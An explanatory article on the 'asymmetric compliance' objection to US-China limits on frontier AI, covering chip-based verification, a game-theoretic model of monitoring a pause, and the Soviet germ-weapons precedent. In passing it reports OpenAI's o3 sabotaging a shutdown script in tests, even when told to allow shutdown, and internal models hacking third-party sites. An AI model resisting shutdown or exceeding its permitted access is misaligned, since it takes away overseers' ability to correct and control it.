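# Asymmetric compliance: would AI agreements bind democracies while their rivals cheat?

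## The argument and the agreements it is about

Asymmetric compliance occurs when one party to an agreement keeps it and another does not. A common objection to international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) is that the United States and its democratic allies would obey them, while China or another authoritarian rival would break them and so take the lead. The objection concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and above all the two countries that build most of these models, the United States (the leader) and China (the follower).

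Critics of arms control raised this objection against naval limits, the ban on germ weapons and nuclear treaties, and the people who now apply it to AI rely on the same cases. It combines several claims that can be true or false separately, some about law and politics, others about chips, satellites and the pace of research. Whether the objection holds also depends heavily on what the agreement would restrict.

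### What an agreement could restrict

Companies train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numerical settings over weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The chips and processing power used to train and run models are called compute. One kind of agreement would cap the compute anyone may use in a single training run, or stop new runs above a certain size. In March 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander sketched a version in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. Both countries would slow the training of new models while continuing inference, the running of models already in use. The two governments would agree beforehand on a "red line" that triggers the pause and on the control measures they would need to see before winding it down.

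An agreement could also restrict research. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Developers have raised the idea of slowing down together. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third-party sites. Both paused training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic has since backed a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favor of coordinating a slowdown. Limits on deployment would govern what people do with a finished model, such as whether a company may release it untested or whether an army may let it launch an attack.

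Proposals for an AI agreement usually start by counting chips, because the largest training runs need buildings full of them, with enough power and cooling to run them. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make the advanced ones. To add up different types, analysts use H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Research and military use are harder to limit this way, since a research idea needs far fewer chips and an army can change how it uses a model by changing software.

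Counting chips also suits the tools states already use for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence of whether parties are keeping an agreement. A government can watch data centers from outside, without the other side's help, using its own satellites, sensors and intercepts (known as national technical means). It can also negotiate inspections modeled on safeguards, the visits and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In Alexander's dialogue, the supporter of a pause expects monitoring of data centers to be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been.

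Chips are still an imperfect measure of capability, because better training methods get more out of the same hardware. A fixed cap on compute therefore restrains less over time. An agreement would have to lower the cap from time to time or also restrict some research, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments have no agreement that limits AI training or research, only a series of talks and some short understandings between leaders. Officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts to that meeting, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.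 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies involved on both sides, reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Talks resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The plan became firmer when Xi visited Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer specifically to systems smarter than people.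 China's State Council announced the same two steps but wrote "AI" throughout, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

At that summit China, which trails the United States in AI, asked for more restraint than the United States wanted. Xi urged safeguards, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has managed the talks for Washington, said on November 10 that he expected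 the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has the fullest account of his remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome more broadly, but it has little substance so far. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

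An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods don't reduce either country's capabilities, so the objection from asymmetric compliance barely applies to them. The military understanding does restrict something, and a government could break it with a software change that no satellite would detect. Bessent nonetheless described it as separate from the competition between the two countries. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese entities rent. Over the next year or two, Asia Society expects channels between technical experts, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures on risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, but no single arms-control treaty. The kind of binding limit that the objection is about is still only a proposal.

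### The five premises

Two publications of 2026 put the case against such a limit with particular force. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* appeared in May, a week before the Beijing summit, and advised Washington to talk but sign nothing. In July came Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Neither publication sets out its reasoning as a formal argument. With the unstated steps filled in, the strongest version has five premises:

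1. Courts and the rule of law make democracies comply with the agreements they join.
2. Their authoritarian rivals intend to cheat.
3. Outsiders cannot see cheating on AI.
4. Even a small lead in AI is decisive.
5. Discovery of the cheating comes too late for an answer.

If all five hold, a democracy that signs gives up its own progress, gets no restraint from its rivals in return, and learns of its mistake too late to recover.

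The premise about courts is a claim about regime type, meaning whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy, and of which kind. Dodge and Hochberg argue that domestic law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so American companies would more or less obey an AI agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They say American institutions also ruled out cheating on Cold War arms agreements while those agreements were in force. The qualification "in force" matters because a law that makes a government comply with a treaty does not usually stop it from withdrawing.

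They write that "Beijing intends to cheat", citing what they regard as a long Chinese habit of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to block enforcement. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about thirty targets, a few months after China's premier had proposed a global plan for governing AI. This evidence supports distrust, but it concerns conduct in other fields. There was no AI agreement for the espionage to break, and a state may spy on a rival while keeping an agreement that suits it. The R Street Institute makes no claim about what Beijing intends and asks only what happens if one party honors a limit and another does not.

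Both publications emphasize most how hard it is to detect a violation. Dodge and Hochberg observe that a model can work on a legal brief in the morning, phishing messages at noon and protein design by evening, with no change that an inspector could find. They conclude that computing time, model weights (the numerical settings that make up a trained model), engineering talent and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or ceilings. They note that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this passage, which they edited, though they repeat the conclusion in their discussion of arms control history. The R Street Institute compares AI with the battleships of the 1920s, whose tonnage treaty partners could measure. It finds no equivalent for AI, because a model's number of parameters (another word for weights) is a poor guide to what the model can do.

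These points are stronger objections to some agreements than to others. The example of the brief and the phishing campaign concerns how a model is used, so it counts heavily against limits on deployment. It counts less against a cap on training, because inspectors would look for chips and power lines and would not need to judge what a model was doing or count its parameters.

The better evidence against chip counting is that present controls leak, as Dodge and Hochberg document. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips whose destination they had allegedly misrepresented. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Yet the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer, in which the United States and its allies deny China hardware, cloud access, software and talent,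 also needs someone to track those chips. They accept that nobody yet polices those routes rigorously, and believe that better enforcement could preserve the Western advantage for up to ten years. Unlike export controls, an agreement would require a view of data centers inside China, but could also bring a right to inspect them.

Proponents offer the least argument for the premise that a small lead is decisive. Dodge and Hochberg hold that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI, and that speed is the only plausible way to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", which means clear technical superiority and the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. Neither they nor the R Street Institute estimate how large a lead would have to be, or how quickly its owner could turn it into power that others could not resist. They worry about breakout, a rush from a restrained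 position to a decisive capability before others can respond. They also argue that violators gain an advantage in knowledge, because arms treaties limited what the United States could learn about the regulated weapons while an unscrupulous adversary went on learning. With AI, the compliant side would lose both the systems themselves and an understanding of the systems it had to defend against.

The two publications describe different failures when they discuss late discovery. The R Street Institute cites the Soviet germ weapons program, which it says the compliant states never saw coming. Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty, where the other parties knew of the violations but lacked the will to act. Better detection would have helped only in the Soviet case. To cover both cases, the fifth premise has to be that no effective response arrives in time, either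 because governments learn of the violations too late or because they hesitate once they know.

### The claim that a pause favors whoever is behind

Dodge and Hochberg give a further reason why China would want an agreement. China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. This version of the claim assumes that China would cheat, and it adds little to the five premises.

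Another form of the argument doesn't depend on cheating. Suppose an agreement caps training at a level that American companies have already reached. Chinese companies could then advance to the cap without breaking the agreement, while the American companies could go no further. The leader's loss depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. If the agreement instead required each side to stop at its current level, the gap would remain. Whether a pause favors the follower therefore depends on how the limit is worded, even if everyone complies. A follower short of chips would also take longer to reach the cap, and Bessent, in the remarks that AsiaOne carried, judged China's effort to build its own chip industry "probably many years behind".

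Dodge and Hochberg also fear that joint institutions would spread the technology. They cite Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Some of the knowledge and trained staff from that program ended up in weapons programs. This is a good argument against sharing advanced models or chips under an AI agreement, but a cap on training does not require such sharing.

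The supporter in Alexander's dialogue also starts from the fact that China is losing the race, and infers that China has more reason than the United States to accept a pause. Both inferences can be right. A country that is behind has something to gain from signing whether or not it intends to comply, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence of its honesty.

### Unilateral and mutual restraint

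Restraint is unilateral when a country limits itself whatever others do, and mutual when each country limits itself only if the others do too. Alexander wrote the dialogue to show how often debates confuse the two. In the dialogue, a supporter proposes a transparent, mutually enforceable agreement between the United States and China, and an opponent keeps answering that America cannot pause alone. The supporter objects that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all ask for an international one.

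The dialogue is a caricature, but the mistake it mocks also appears in serious work. The R Street Institute's paper is mostly about treaties that several states signed, but it then warns that if the United States "volunteers to limit or control its AI firms", other nations could use the opportunity to catch up. That warning is about unilateral restraint, and the history of broken treaties is hardly relevant to it.

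Alexander's supporter concedes two objections to a mutual pause. China might refuse to sign, leaving no agreement to break, or it might sign and then secretly defect. The argument from asymmetric compliance concerns the second possibility. Dodge and Hochberg distinguish mutual from unilateral restraint, but they argue that restraint which is mutual on paper would become unilateral in practice, without the compliant side knowing. Pointing out that the proposed agreement is mutual therefore does not answer them. A reply has to show that the democracies would learn when the other side had stopped complying, and would then stop complying themselves.

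### Covert violation and open exit

An agreement can also fail through open exit, when a party publicly leaves, whether or not the terms allow it. In a covert violation, by contrast, the violator secretly breaks the agreement while remaining a party to it. The R Street Institute distinguishes the two, giving Soviet germ weapons as an example of covert violation and Japan's 1934 withdrawal from the naval treaty system as an example of open exit. It attributes both to the difficulty of verification and how little defectors stand to lose. But verification had little to do with Japan's departure as the institute describes it, because a formal withdrawal needs no detecting. The institute's complaint is that the remaining navies had spent years planning around the limits and could not adjust quickly. The remedy is to stay ready to resume, which for AI would mean keeping the chips, staff and plans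 needed to restart training soon after a rival left.

Democracies can also withdraw from a treaty openly. The law may bind a government while the treaty is in force but still let it leave when it suspects a rival of cheating, or when an election changes its policy. The premise about courts therefore supports only the claim that a democracy is unlikely to secretly violate a treaty on a large scale, which is narrower than the claim its defenders sometimes make.

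### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument concludes that signing would leave democracies worse off than not signing. To support that conclusion, it needs only a difference in behavior, a gain large enough to matter, and some reason why the compliant side would not respond in time, which is less than the five premises as stated.

The difference in behavior comes from the first two premises, and the argument would still work with weaker versions of both. It requires only that Beijing would cheat if the chance looked good, even if it has no intention of cheating today, and that democracies would comply while they believed the other side was complying. It does require that democracies be less ready to cheat than their rivals. If both were equally ready, the agreement might be worthless, but it would not give anyone the lead.

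The argument requires only that cheating be either invisible or discovered too late. If a violation stays hidden until it succeeds, the speed of the response doesn't matter. If it is discovered earlier, the outcome depends on the response window, the time a compliant party has to detect a secret advance and act before it becomes decisive. Suppose, for illustration, that a covert project (a secret AI development effort that breaks an agreement) needs 24 months to reach a decisive capability. If foreign intelligence finds it after nine months and the democracies need another twelve to restore their position, they finish with three months to spare. If the project needs only twelve months, the same response finishes nine months too late.

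The example also shows why the argument needs the premise that a small lead is decisive. If a violator must build up a large advantage and hold it for years, the other parties have a long time to respond, and even slow detection may be good enough. But if a lead of a few months is decisive, almost no verification system would be fast enough. How good verification has to be therefore depends on the premise that the two publications defend least.

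The argument also assumes that the winner of the race could safely use the AI it had built. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite evidence that casts doubt on this. In tests by the research group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They write that AI is developing "a mind of their own" and call it incredibly important to control its spread, yet they leave out this danger when they consider what a cheater would gain. If advanced AI threatens the state that builds it as well as that state's rivals, the two sides share a mutual vulnerability, meaning that the other's actions or a shared danger could gravely harm either of them. A secret project would then expose its owner to some of the risk that the agreement was meant to avoid, and the gain from cheating would be smaller than the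 argument assumes.

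## When secret cheating pays

Whether a secret violation is worth attempting depends on how much the cheater would gain and how likely the other side is to find out in time. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can combine the two. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies it to a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower. Gan accepts the concern that rivals will cheat and applies it to democracies too, by assuming that either government will cheat whenever it would benefit.

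Gan wanted a test for proposals such as Plan A, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The worked example is a shorter pause of 36 months that begins when AI can do the engineering work of building new models. During the pause, both countries refrain from building AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field.

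### The prisoners' dilemma

Each government either pauses or advances. The table gives the value of each outcome, with the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The leader and the follower each get 3.2 by advancing while the other pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both advance, and 0.6 by pausing while the other advances. Payoffs in this order create a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both paused. Without monitoring, both therefore advance and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

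Gan builds these numbers from assumptions about what governments care about. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control of the world that advanced AI creates is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that breaks out successfully takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A breakout is worth 80 percent of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2. Mutual restraint is worth 90 percent of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. Each country gains 1.5 by moving from a race to mutual restraint, 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money it saves.

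Another economic model, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), produces a prisoners' dilemma from the simpler assumption that governments care more about being ahead of their rivals than about being safe. They see strategic defeat as immediate and the loss of control over AI as distant, so a country that pauses alone makes itself worse off by its own standards. Both models explain why unilateral restraint is unattractive. An agreement has to change the payoff from advancing in secret, and monitoring can do that by turning a guaranteed payoff of 3.2 into a gamble that may end at 1.0.

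### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The odds of that gamble depend on how long the other side has to notice. If the follower cheats, Gan takes this to be the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay in restarting.

A follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed *a*, and it learns from the leader by copying published or stolen methods and by training its models on the output of the leader's models (known as distillation). Gan calls this learning diffusion, and assumes that it closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining capability gap *G* each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this rate:

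dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from an initial gap G₀, the gap after *t* months is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting this to zero and solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

T∗ = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with 80 percent of its progress coming from diffusion. Then *u* is about 3.9 and diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month, so catching up takes ln(4.9) divided by 0.13, or roughly 12 months. At its initial speed the follower would need only six months, but it slows down because there is less left to copy as it approaches the leader, and near the end it has only its own research to rely on. A follower that had never copied anything would not slow down, so a six-month lead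 over it would last six months.

Gan's model assumes the 12-month catch-up time. The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. In August 2026, the group estimated that the American lead was four to eight months but that China would take about a year to catch up with a halted United States, because so much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan's formula calculates how much copying this estimate implies. With an eight-month lead, 58 percent of the follower's progress must come from copying, and with a four-month lead, 94 percent. The full version of the model, in which research speeds up as models improve, gives 81 percent for a six-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly. If it were 41 percent, the catch-up time would be 7.6 months.

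Policy can also lengthen catch-up time. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security at AI companies would slow diffusion, and chip controls would slow the follower's research. Dodge and Hochberg recommend chip controls as an alternative to an agreement, but in this model the controls would also give the parties to an agreement more time to catch a cheat.

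### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan measures monitoring by the number of findings it would produce per month, on average, while a country was cheating. Call this number *m*. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that a cheater gets through a response window of *w* months without one is e^(−mw). If a finding does arrive in time, the other country restarts its own program and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the alternative, waiting while the rival advances, pays only 0.6. Cheating fails to pay when the gamble is worth no more than compliance:

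3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This holds when the chance of escaping detection is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives Gan's condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

With a window of 12 months, deterring secret cheating requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month (0.383/12). At that rate, a cheater would go undetected for 31 months on average, and the chance of being caught within the window is only about 32 percent. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater who is caught loses 1.5 compared with compliance, while one who escapes gains only 0.7.

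The reasoning is older than the debate about AI. Avenhaus recounts in *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004) that the US arms control agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s. In the basic version of these games, a state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below b/(b + d), where *b* is what it loses if caught and *d* is what it gains if not. Gan's payoffs make *b* 1.5 and *d* 0.7, which gives the same 68 percent. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) added a "critical time" within which inspectors must find a violation. Gan's contribution is to derive that time from the pace of AI research and to set a limit on what governments will pay for monitoring.

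The limit exists because monitoring is costly and both countries must agree to bear the cost. Gan sets it at 27 units of payoff per country for each monthly finding. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. In general, the highest *m* a country will accept is its gain from cooperation divided by the unit cost of monitoring. The 0.032 required at the start of the pause is below this limit. Monitoring at that level costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing, so an agreement is possible.

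Monitoring doesn't guarantee compliance, though. A government that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too, so a race remains a stable outcome of the same game. If each government were as certain that the other intends to cheat as Dodge and Hochberg are that Beijing does, that belief could be enough to start a race.

### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

At the minimum level of monitoring that deters a breakout, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Deterrence therefore protects the compliant side only if the rival decides not to try, which requires the rival to see the payoffs roughly as Gan does, and it might not. By Gan's formula, if either government valued a breakout at more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2, no level of monitoring that both governments would accept could deter that government, even on the first day.

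Preventing breakouts requires far more monitoring than deterring them. To hold the chance of success to 10 percent with a 12-month window, the agreement would need ln(10)/12, or 0.19 findings a month. That is six times the amount needed for deterrence and more than three times the most that both countries would accept, 0.056, which would let about half of all attempts succeed. In this example, a government could therefore find an acceptable agreement only if it were satisfied with making cheating not worth the risk, rather than nearly certain to fail.

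Governments argued over the same choice during the Cold War. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded in 1985 that the only workable standard for verification was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. It also observed that arguments about verification were often really about military doctrine. People who thought small changes to an already huge arsenal mattered little were content with "adequate" verification, while those who saw value in a slight superiority demanded more. The dispute over AI is similar, since anyone who thinks a lead of a few months is decisive will want prevention.

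The 68 percent applies only to attempts, so an agreement's overall risk also depends on how likely an attempt is. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force its members to act, at around 20 percent. That estimate accounts for the possibility that neither side tries anything significant. The same author thinks the deal is more likely to break down or degrade in some other way, with a chance of about 50 percent over ten years.

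### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, doubling their compute every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret program that starts a year into the pause begins at the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but it has twice the research capacity, so it takes less time to catch up with the paused leader. The leader then has less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

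| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0 throughout. The payoff from cooperation is still slightly higher at month 18 but clearly lower by month 24, because the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breakout then exceeds the agreement's benefit. The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, when the window for detecting a breakout has fallen to 6.89 months. A fixed standard for inspectors, such as finding violations within ten months, would fail even earlier without anyone noticing. Ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that began cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader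 before the ten months were up.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, after which a breakout could not succeed before the leader's scheduled restart at month 36. At double the cost, no agreement is possible even at the start. Cooperation also ends sooner if the compliant country is slow to respond. It ends at month 14.8 if that country needs one month to restart its program, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. These dates give a rough estimate of how much sooner cooperation would end if the country let staff disperse or hardware fall out of use during a pause.

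The parties could also make cooperation more valuable by committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader does and having inspectors check it. Gan calculates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third. With the same capability gap and catch-up times, the agreement would then last until month 25.5.

Compute doesn't have to keep growing during a pause, since governments could limit new chips as well as new training. Plan A nonetheless favors more compute, partly because developers could then use safer algorithms that waste computing power, and partly because chips are easier to guard than ideas. The drawback is what Plan A calls "dry tinder", a stock of chips that would make AI development much faster and more dangerous if the deal collapsed. To address this, Plan A would put the new American data centers in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones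 in Canada, where each country could destroy its own before the other seized them. Freezing the stock of chips would be simpler. It would also stop the window from shrinking in Gan's model, where only growing compute shrinks it, though in practice better training methods could have a similar effect.

When rivals are closely matched, the follower needs less time to catch up, even at the beginning. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, such rivals cannot start an agreement, but at half that cost they could.

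If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and the response window is the time the cheater needs to build a decisive lead. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. These results suggest that an agreement would be easier to police while one country is clearly ahead than after the other has caught up.

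### How much weight the example can bear

Gan offers the months as illustrations, not forecasts. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and modest changes to the inputs change the results substantially. If the leader expected to win 60 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

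The results depend just as much on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The game gives a race a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the scenario on which Gan bases the rest of the model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is 28 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement lapses almost at once. The model also assumes a prisoners' dilemma, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that this is only one of several possible games, depending on how much governments fear losing control of AI. Whichever of these assumptions holds,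 a shorter window or a stronger temptation to cheat requires more monitoring, and there is a limit to how much both sides will accept.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Including that risk would lower the limit on monitoring and end cooperation sooner.

Gan also assumes that findings are always true. Avenhaus shows that when they can be false, an inspector who could choose whether to inspect would stop if a state were certain to comply, because inspecting risks false alarms. The state would then gain from cheating again. It will comply fully only if the inspector commits publicly and credibly to a level of scrutiny. Two governments could write such a commitment into an agreement, and the countries in Gan's model in effect make one by paying for monitoring in advance. But if a false alarm led both to restart their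 programs, each would lose the 1.5 that the agreement was worth.

The model is less complete on cheating by the leader. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from the model of AI research but fixes the leader's window at 12 months. People who raise the objection assume that a democratic leader would comply, so this window doesn't affect their argument. But China would have no reason to assume so, and an agreement has to satisfy both sides. If the leader's window also shrank as its compute grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

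Gan assumes that the cheating follower runs its whole normal research program in secret. This is closer than it seems to the estimate behind Plan A, that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Gan attributes so much of the follower's progress to copying that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could match the speed of the follower's own research. Whether a project of even that size could stay hidden is covered separately in the model, by the number *m*.

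The result hardest to reconcile with the objection is that a follower can cheat from the first day and still finish second. Suppose the leader does nothing until its scheduled restart at month 36. The follower overtakes the halted leader after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. When the leader restarts with three years of accumulated chips, it passes the follower and reaches expert-beating AI at month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the breakout payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before either side finished.

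*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement instead by how much the first defector raises its chance of winning the race. By that standard, Gan's follower would gain nothing from cheating, even if the leader never noticed. This result depends on the follower being weak at doing its own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader could finish the race in less than two years, while the leader was still paused.

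## The Soviet biological weapons program and the American renunciation

The agreement in Gan's model depends on monitoring that both countries pay for, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no monitoring. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, while the United States got rid of its own weapons. Few cases fit the argument from asymmetric compliance so closely, and the R Street Institute uses the Soviet program as its example of covert violation.

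### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program on November 25, 1969. Wampler (2001), in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, a collection of declassified documents, traces the decision to a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested that April. The Vietnam War had sharpened public criticism of chemical and biological weapons, and Laird expected more. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave National Security Advisor Henry Kissinger studies arguing that germ weapons carried high risks and had little military use. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the stocks, and Laird favored keeping only defensive research. Nixon also wanted credit as a peacemaker, and he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson couldn't have made the decision.

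In February 1970, Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had thought only one of the toxins in the arsenal worth further research. But *Biological warfare*, a review of the program's history in Issues in Science and Technology, says the program as a whole had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon stopped it. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses.

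Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before there was a treaty to sign, and he asked for nothing from Moscow in return. The United States would have given up its weapons even if the Soviet Union had refused to join the Convention. The treaty was not the reason for the American decision, though it may have made it harder for later presidents to rebuild the weapons.

### A ban without inspectors

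Britain, which had also abandoned its program, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, his written testimony to Congress, that American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text between them. They dropped two provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. The Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its IAEA safeguards, it gave nobody a right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. States signed it in April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

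Later attempts to fill this gap did not get far. Members have had a yearly exchange of information about their laboratories since 1987, but many don't take part. Negotiators eventually drafted a protocol that would have added monitoring, but in July 2001 the Bush administration refused to sign it. Wampler reports that the administration doubted whether anyone could verify compliance and worried about exposing American biodefense work and confidential business information. Only Moscow chose to cheat, but both superpowers had removed inspections from the treaty, and the United States later opposed restoring them partly to protect its own secrets.

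### The secret expansion

The Soviet program began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the ban on biological weapons, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision only between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still secret. On either dating, Moscow had already decided to break the ban when it signed. This strongly supports the premise that an authoritarian rival may join an agreement intending to cheat.

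The enlarged program had four main parts, belonging to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and to a new organization called Biopreparat. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, gave the military access to civilian scientists and a plausible reason for building laboratories and factories. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby plants, which would begin mass production only if the leadership expected a major war.

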